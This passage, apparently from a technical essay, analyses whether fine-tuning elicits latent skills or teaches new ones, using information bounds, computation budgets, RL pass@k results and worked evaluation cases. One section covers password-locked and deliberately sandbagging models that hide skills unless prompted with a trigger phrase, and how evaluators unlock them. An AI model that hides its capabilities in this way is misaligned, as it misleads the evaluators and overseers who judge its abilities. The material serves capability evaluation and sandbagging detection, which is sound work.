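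A further experiment with rule 54 tested whether more computation can make a long description unnecessary. One kind of model predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while another wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter description, and its epiplexity grew with the budget, probably because the models were learning which patterns recur and how they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned the short rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. Go has the same trade-off between a long list of learned patterns and a short program that takes longer to run.

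The order of the data also affected how much structure a model learned. The experimenters trained models on records of chess games with the final position either before or after the moves. Working out the position from the moves is easy, while working out the moves from the position takes more understanding of the board. Putting the position first led to higher epiplexity. After further training, the position-first models were also better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. A learner with unlimited computation would find the same information in both orders.

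Epiplexity doesn't yet give an evaluator a number for a particular skill. As noted earlier, it doesn't separate the skill from other structure. The paper's measurements also start from untrained networks. The definition allows for a learner that already has a pretrained model, but the paper leaves that case for later work. The theory also guarantees much less than the experiments suggest. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the paper proves that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which could be only a few dozen bits for a million bits of data.

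### Can reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its base?

Reinforcement learning for language models also combines few bits with a lot of computation. It may mostly raise the probability of solutions the model can already produce, or it may lead the model to work out new ones, as AlphaGo Zero did.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when k is large. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using the same prompt for both models in each pair and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

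The trained models did better with one attempt, but with more attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that it did not train on.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

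On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved. Picking one attempt out of 256 takes 8 bits, so for most of the problems the trained model solved, 256 attempts by the base model and 8 bits to pick a correct one would have been enough.

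Lucky guesses could inflate these scores. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the base model's written reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case. The programming results are also reassuring, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

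By contrast, a model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the earlier bit counts for written solutions and rewards.

Yue and colleagues suggest a reason language models haven't repeated AlphaGo Zero's success. The number of possible texts is so large that a model needs pretraining to earn rewards regularly, but pretraining keeps the model close to solutions it would already have produced.

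#### Gains that the average can hide

Pass@256 can fall even when a model has gained new abilities, if it loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with success probability p contributes 1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁶ to pass@256, which is already almost exactly 1 at p = 1/8. Further training on that problem can't raise the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model no longer solves some other problems. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised the average score at one attempt only from 37.3% to 37.7% on two difficult benchmarks, while the score at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

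The team also found problems that the base model had failed 256 times but solved during ordinary training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model with a true pass rate of 0.2% on a problem would still fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time. Some of these problems may only have needed more attempts, and a fresh set of attempts by the base model would show how many.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. There was no correct solution to reinforce, so training could only make the failed attempts less likely. At a pass rate of 1%, eight failures supply only about 0.1 bits, so the rewards can't have contained the solutions. Moving away from failed approaches seems to have led the model to others it could already produce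 but rarely did.

#### Help from a teacher

The largest recent gains at 256 attempts come from methods that use a teacher. Cai, Fang and colleagues compared five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then returned to reinforcement learning.

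Even sixty solutions would carry 360,000 bits at 6,000 bits each, the figure estimated earlier for a 5,000-token trace. So although the result is good evidence that training can move a model past its old limit, it doesn't show that computation alone did so. The same applies to *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), in which teacher-guided training on 128 problems the model had been unable to solve matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems.

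#### New combinations of old skills

Puzzles with a known structure give clearer evidence that a model can work out a skill missing from its fine-tuning data. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes removing every puzzle with the solution pattern A/B + C, and all longer patterns built from it, from the training set. The base model sometimes wrote such expressions but very rarely for the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the missing patterns, the short one before the longer ones.

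*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports something similar for programs that simulate moving objects. Qwen3-4B-Instruct earned almost no reward for about 200 training steps, and then its success rate jumped to about 70%. It also solved 60–70% of tests that combined features it had practiced only separately, such as a moving box and gravity. Its success rate stayed near zero on tests with qualitatively new kinds of motion.

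In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to what the base model can do before training. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it knows every step but can't combine them, training can teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but learned nothing because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples showing the steps combined was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

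These results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems mostly elicits skills the models already have, but can also teach new combinations of them. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance may differ in the leading companies' much larger training runs.

### Setting a computation budget for latent skills

One reply to the Go objection is to call a skill latent only if the base model can reach the required score within a stated limit on added information and computation. Pass@256 sets such a limit, at 8 bits and 256 attempts. Some limit is necessary because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A random Go player would likewise eventually beat a champion, but almost certainly not within 256 games, so the untrained AlphaGo Zero lacked the skill by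 this standard.

The answer is less clear if the budget includes training. Assume a game lasts 200 moves. With 1,600 simulations per move, 29 million games take about 9 × 10¹² evaluations of the network. If the network has 40 million weights and uses each of them at all 361 points, one evaluation takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, and the whole run takes about 3 × 10²³. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* says training Meta's Llama 3 70B took 10²⁵ operations, so learning Go from scratch would take about 3% of that.

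Suppose a language model of that size knows only the rules of Go. Go is latent in the model if an evaluator allows 5% of the model's pretraining computation, but not if the evaluator allows 1%. Neither percentage is more correct, but an evaluator worried about misuse can sensibly choose one by estimating how much computation the people in question could afford. The answer will change as computing gets cheaper, even if the model stays the same.

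### Reporting bits and computation separately

The other reply is to report both quantities and leave the cutoff to the reader. Here are the figures for several training runs discussed so far:

| Training run | Information supplied, at most | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| One mathematics problem about a sail | About 21 bits, plus the problem's wording | 1.9 million attempts |
| TinyLoRA with 13 numbers | 208 bits kept in the update | 90,000 attempts |
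| AlphaGo Zero | About 2,400 bits of rules, plus general training code | 29 million games |
| s1 | About 5.6 million bits | Five passes through 1,000 solutions |

The two figures for AlphaGo Zero show that the data supplied very little and that the computation was enormous, so a reader has no reason to make the original mistake of concluding that random weights could play Go.

But the sail problem also involves few bits and many attempts, and there the evidence favored elicitation. The two cases differ in what the base models could do with little computation. Before training, the model in the sail experiment already solved 36% of the MATH500 problems in one attempt, and an irrelevant prompt greatly improved a larger model of the same family without any training. Neither a prompt nor a few attempts would have made the untrained Go network play well. An evaluator should therefore report the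 least computation that produces the skill, along with the amount the developer used.

Computation used during the test needs to be counted separately. When AlphaGo Zero chose moves with the trained network alone, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, it was 5,185. A 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. The weights were the same in both cases, so the gain of over 2,000 points came from the search. An evaluator who compared a base model without search to a trained model with search would wrongly attribute that gain to training.

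## Reaching a verdict and checking it on models with known skills

Bit counts support a verdict only if they all concern the same skill, the same test and the same base model. An evaluator can collect them in this order:

1. Write down the skill, the test, the score that counts as success and the exact checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. Try that checkpoint with a better prompt and, if guessing is hopeless, with several attempts per question. If it reaches the score, the skill was latent and the evaluator can stop.
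2. Find an upper limit, B, on the information that training supplied. For demonstrations, this is the smallest description length found. For reinforcement learning, it is the entropy of the rewards or the length of the answer key. Add any informative prompts and outside text, and any choices that the developer made by looking at test scores.
3. Fine-tune on data sets of several sizes and measure the excess description length for each.
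4. Look for a smaller update that reaches the same score, and call its size U.
5. Find a lower limit, K, on the information that the score requires.
6. Record how much computation the developer used, and the least that is enough.
7. Compare B and U with K, run control experiments if the comparison leaves the question open, and use the table below to decide.

Step 5 usually works only for skills with an arbitrary part, such as a cipher key, so the verdict on other skills depends mostly on the control experiments.

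| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The base model reaches the score with a better prompt or a few attempts | Elicited |
| B or U is far below K, and training used little computation | Elicited, except perhaps for a small missing part |
| Random rewards or unrelated data produce nearly the whole gain | Elicited |
| The data hold few bits, but the skill follows from known rules and training used enormous computation | Taught, through computation |
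| B is above K, and the model improves only on material that the data contain | Taught |
| B is above K, and the model improves a lot on material that the data contain and a little on other material | Mixed |
| B and K are both small | Undetermined until the evaluator checks the data for the missing fact |
| B is above K, or K is unknown, and the controls are inconclusive | Undetermined |

Doshi and Stickland (2024) give an example of the third row in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, a study of "unlearning", training that is supposed to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Further training on unrelated data restored performance almost completely. Those data contained nothing about the subject, so the knowledge must have stayed in the model.

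Other rows depend on what counts as a large or small measurement. For example, Donoway and colleagues observed that small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the excess description length per trained parameter passed a threshold. This threshold was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits when the skill was latent and 1 bit or more when it was new. No theory explains these values yet, so they may not apply to other models. It is safer to try the whole procedure first on models whose skills are already known.

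### Models with a locked skill

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by deliberately hiding skills. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, such as "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model's performance with the password shows that it still has the skill, even though it seems incompetent without it. The team then tried to restore the skill without the password.

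For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written response is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize. The total number of bits may be similar in the two cases. At an assumed 1 bit per token, a 400-token program contains 400 bits, and 200 answers to four-choice questions contain at most 400 bits, at 2 bits each.

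Fine-tuning usually restored the skill on material the training didn't cover, too. Training on 512 examples from one area of mathematics fully restored performance in the other areas. Unlocking also carried over between programming and mathematics, even when each had its own password, though on MMLU the effect varied by subject. This transfer is a useful sign of elicitation, because programming solutions contain very little about how to do algebra.

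Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining code errors, but only if the locked model's poor answers were right often enough. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the problems, so there were few correct answers to reinforce. An evaluator who tried only reinforcement learning might have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics.

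The team also fine-tuned locked models on a few of the weak model's answers. Performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though good demonstrations had a much larger effect. The weak model's answers don't demonstrate the hidden skill, so a small part of the unlocking probably comes from disturbing the lock.

Locked models may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their models had practiced the hidden skill during locking, which may make it easier to reach than a skill that is latent for other reasons.

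Later work has confirmed the main result and found exceptions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues restored full performance in every deliberately underperforming model by training on a single correct demonstration of the task. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't underperforming on purpose. A jump in performance after one demonstration can therefore reveal a latent skill, but it doesn't show that the model was concealing it.

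Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made models that were harder to unlock, and only fine-tuning worked for programming. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that prompting worked better than fine-tuning for two password-locked Mistral models. They scored 58% and 51% with five worked examples in the prompt, but averaged only 39% and 21% after fine-tuning with LoRA, and 28% and 18% after full fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that an alternative method, grafting, recovered 99% of the hidden performance in one locked Mistral model but 44% in a Gemma model. An evaluator should therefore try several methods and keep the best result.

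### Secrets that no base model can know

The procedure must also give the right verdict when fine-tuning did teach something. The simplest test uses random information created after the base model's training has ended. Suppose the evaluator invents 200 names and assigns each name one of 16 colors at random. Specifying the colors takes 200 × log₂ 16 = 800 bits, which neither earlier training nor any amount of computation could supply. If the model knows the colors after fine-tuning, it learned them from the fine-tuning data. A verdict of "elicited" would mean that the evaluator had made a mistake, such as leaving some of the data out of the count.

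In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) assigned random birth years to invented people. They trained a model on 628 of these facts and tested it on others it had not seen. Its best score was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Because the facts were random, learning some of them barely helped with the rest.

They used the same split to test whether unlearning had removed real facts. They retrained each model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on others that can't be inferred from those. The models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because unlearning might have hidden each fact separately.

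A secret also has to be absent from the test prompt, or the model may copy it from there. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes planting random four-digit codes in fine-tuning data. When the code was visible in the context during training, the model learned to copy whatever code it saw there. If the experimenters swapped in a new code, the model gave the new one. When they removed the code, they could not detect that the model had stored any of the original code's 13.3 bits.

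*Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) recommends scoring the whole secret, since a score based on the first 20 tokens can miss errors near the end. It also recommends sampling several attempts and testing decoys that have the right format but the wrong content, because otherwise a model that has learned only the format may seem to have memorized the secret.

### Telling a procedure from remembered answers

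In the tic-tac-toe part of Taylor and colleagues' exercise, most models won nearly every game after training on one demonstration. Taylor and colleagues note that a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves, because the opponent always played the same way. If the win takes three moves, those moves contain at most log₂(9 × 7 × 5) = 8.3 bits. Comparing 8.3 bits with the size of a full tic-tac-toe strategy would wrongly suggest that the skill was latent. K has to be the least information needed to pass the actual test, and here a list of three moves was enough. That list would have been useless against an opponent that varied its play.

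Good held-out tests change the content but keep the method. They can make familiar problems harder or combine familiar steps in new ways. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that models improved on harder versions of their training problems, though the gains shrank as difficulty increased. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model applies a series of functions to a string of characters. There are 24 functions, which the prompts name but don't define. Some tests use combinations that never appeared in training, so remembering old answers isn't enough.

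An evaluator could turn this setup into a mixed case with a known answer. If the base model can already carry out all 24 functions, assigning their names at random creates a secret of log₂(24!), or about 79 bits. A sound procedure should then detect that fine-tuning taught the names and that the ability to carry out the functions was already latent.

### Fifty labels and fifty solutions

In a hypothetical case, two developers each want a model to identify which workshop made a piece of pottery from a description of the maker's mark. They start from different base models, and each trains on 50 examples. The first developer uses multiple-choice questions with only the correct letter as the answer. The second uses solutions of 3,000 tokens each, in which an expert identifies a mark by comparing it with about a dozen others.

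The test has 600 questions about other marks, each with four possible workshops. Both models score 30% before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, and better prompts don't raise either base model above 35%. The workshops chose their marks arbitrarily, so knowing one mark doesn't help with another, and no amount of computation would reveal the answers.

For N unrelated questions with k equally likely answers, a score of a takes at least

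K = N · [log₂ k − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂(k − 1)] bits,

where h is the same entropy function as for pass-or-fail rewards. The bracket is the uncertainty about each answer at the start minus the uncertainty that remains at that score. Here K = 600 × (2 − 0.722 − 0.317), or about 577 bits.

The 50 letters hold at most 100 bits, but the prequential total is 64 bits. Choosing the best of eight learning rates adds 3, so B is 67 bits. The base model must already have held at least 577 − 67 = 510 bits about the marks. This holds even if some training answers leaked information about the test, since they could not have leaked more than 67 bits. The held-out loss is 1.04 bits per letter, so the excess description length is 64 − 50 × 1.04 = 12 bits, which is very little for a gain of 50 percentage points. The verdict is that the letters elicited the skill.

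At 1.5 bits per token, the 50 solutions contain at most 225,000 bits, almost 400 times K. The data could easily have contained the skill, so the evaluator can't reach a verdict from the bit count alone. The solutions name the workshop for 450 of the 600 marks in the test. The evaluator scores the model separately on those marks and also retrains the base model on the 50 final answers without the solutions.

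| Training | 450 marks named in the solutions | 150 other marks | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50 final answers only | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 50 full solutions | 92% | 44% | 80% |

The final answers raise the score by 13 points even though they concern marks outside the test, so that part of the gain must come from knowledge the model already had. The bit count alone could not have shown this, because a score of 43% takes only about 66 bits, which 50 letters could hold.

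The full solutions add 49 points for the marks they name and almost nothing for the others, which is strong evidence of teaching. Another explanation is that those 450 marks are better known and long solutions are better at bringing out what the model knows about them. To check this, the evaluator adds 40 invented marks to the solutions, assigns each to a workshop at random and repeats the training. The model gets 36 of the 40 right, whereas guessing would get about 10. Solutions of this kind can therefore teach marks about as well as the real results suggest. The verdict is mixed, with most of the gain coming from teaching.

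### Misreading the results

Most of the 225,000-bit upper limit for the second developer's model probably comes from the expert's choice of words, so we can't say the model learned that many bits about pottery. The 510 bits for the other base model are a lower limit, and that model may have known much more about pottery than the test required.

A model can also absorb many bits without getting better at the task. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though they got better at predicting held-out traces. At the earlier estimate of 6,000 bits per trace, the 29 traces hold about 174,000 bits, and much of what the smaller models learned from them was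 probably style. An evaluator who looked only at excess description length could have mistaken that learning for a new skill.

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out too much when a skill is partly present before training. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied how models learn the identification numbers of medical terms. Models learned these more accurately for terms that the base model already had some latent knowledge of. The study treats learning as a matter of speed, and notes that two models can reach similar final scores through different mixtures of early learning, late learning and forgetting. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise divides post-training into four regimes instead of two.

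In the pottery case, the evaluator can report that 13 of the 50 points came from the final answers alone and that nearly all of the other 37 came from facts in the solutions about particular marks. This is more useful to someone worried about misuse than either one-word verdict. Anyone with the second base model and 50 answer letters could get the first 13 points, but the rest would require the expert's solutions or another source of the same facts.
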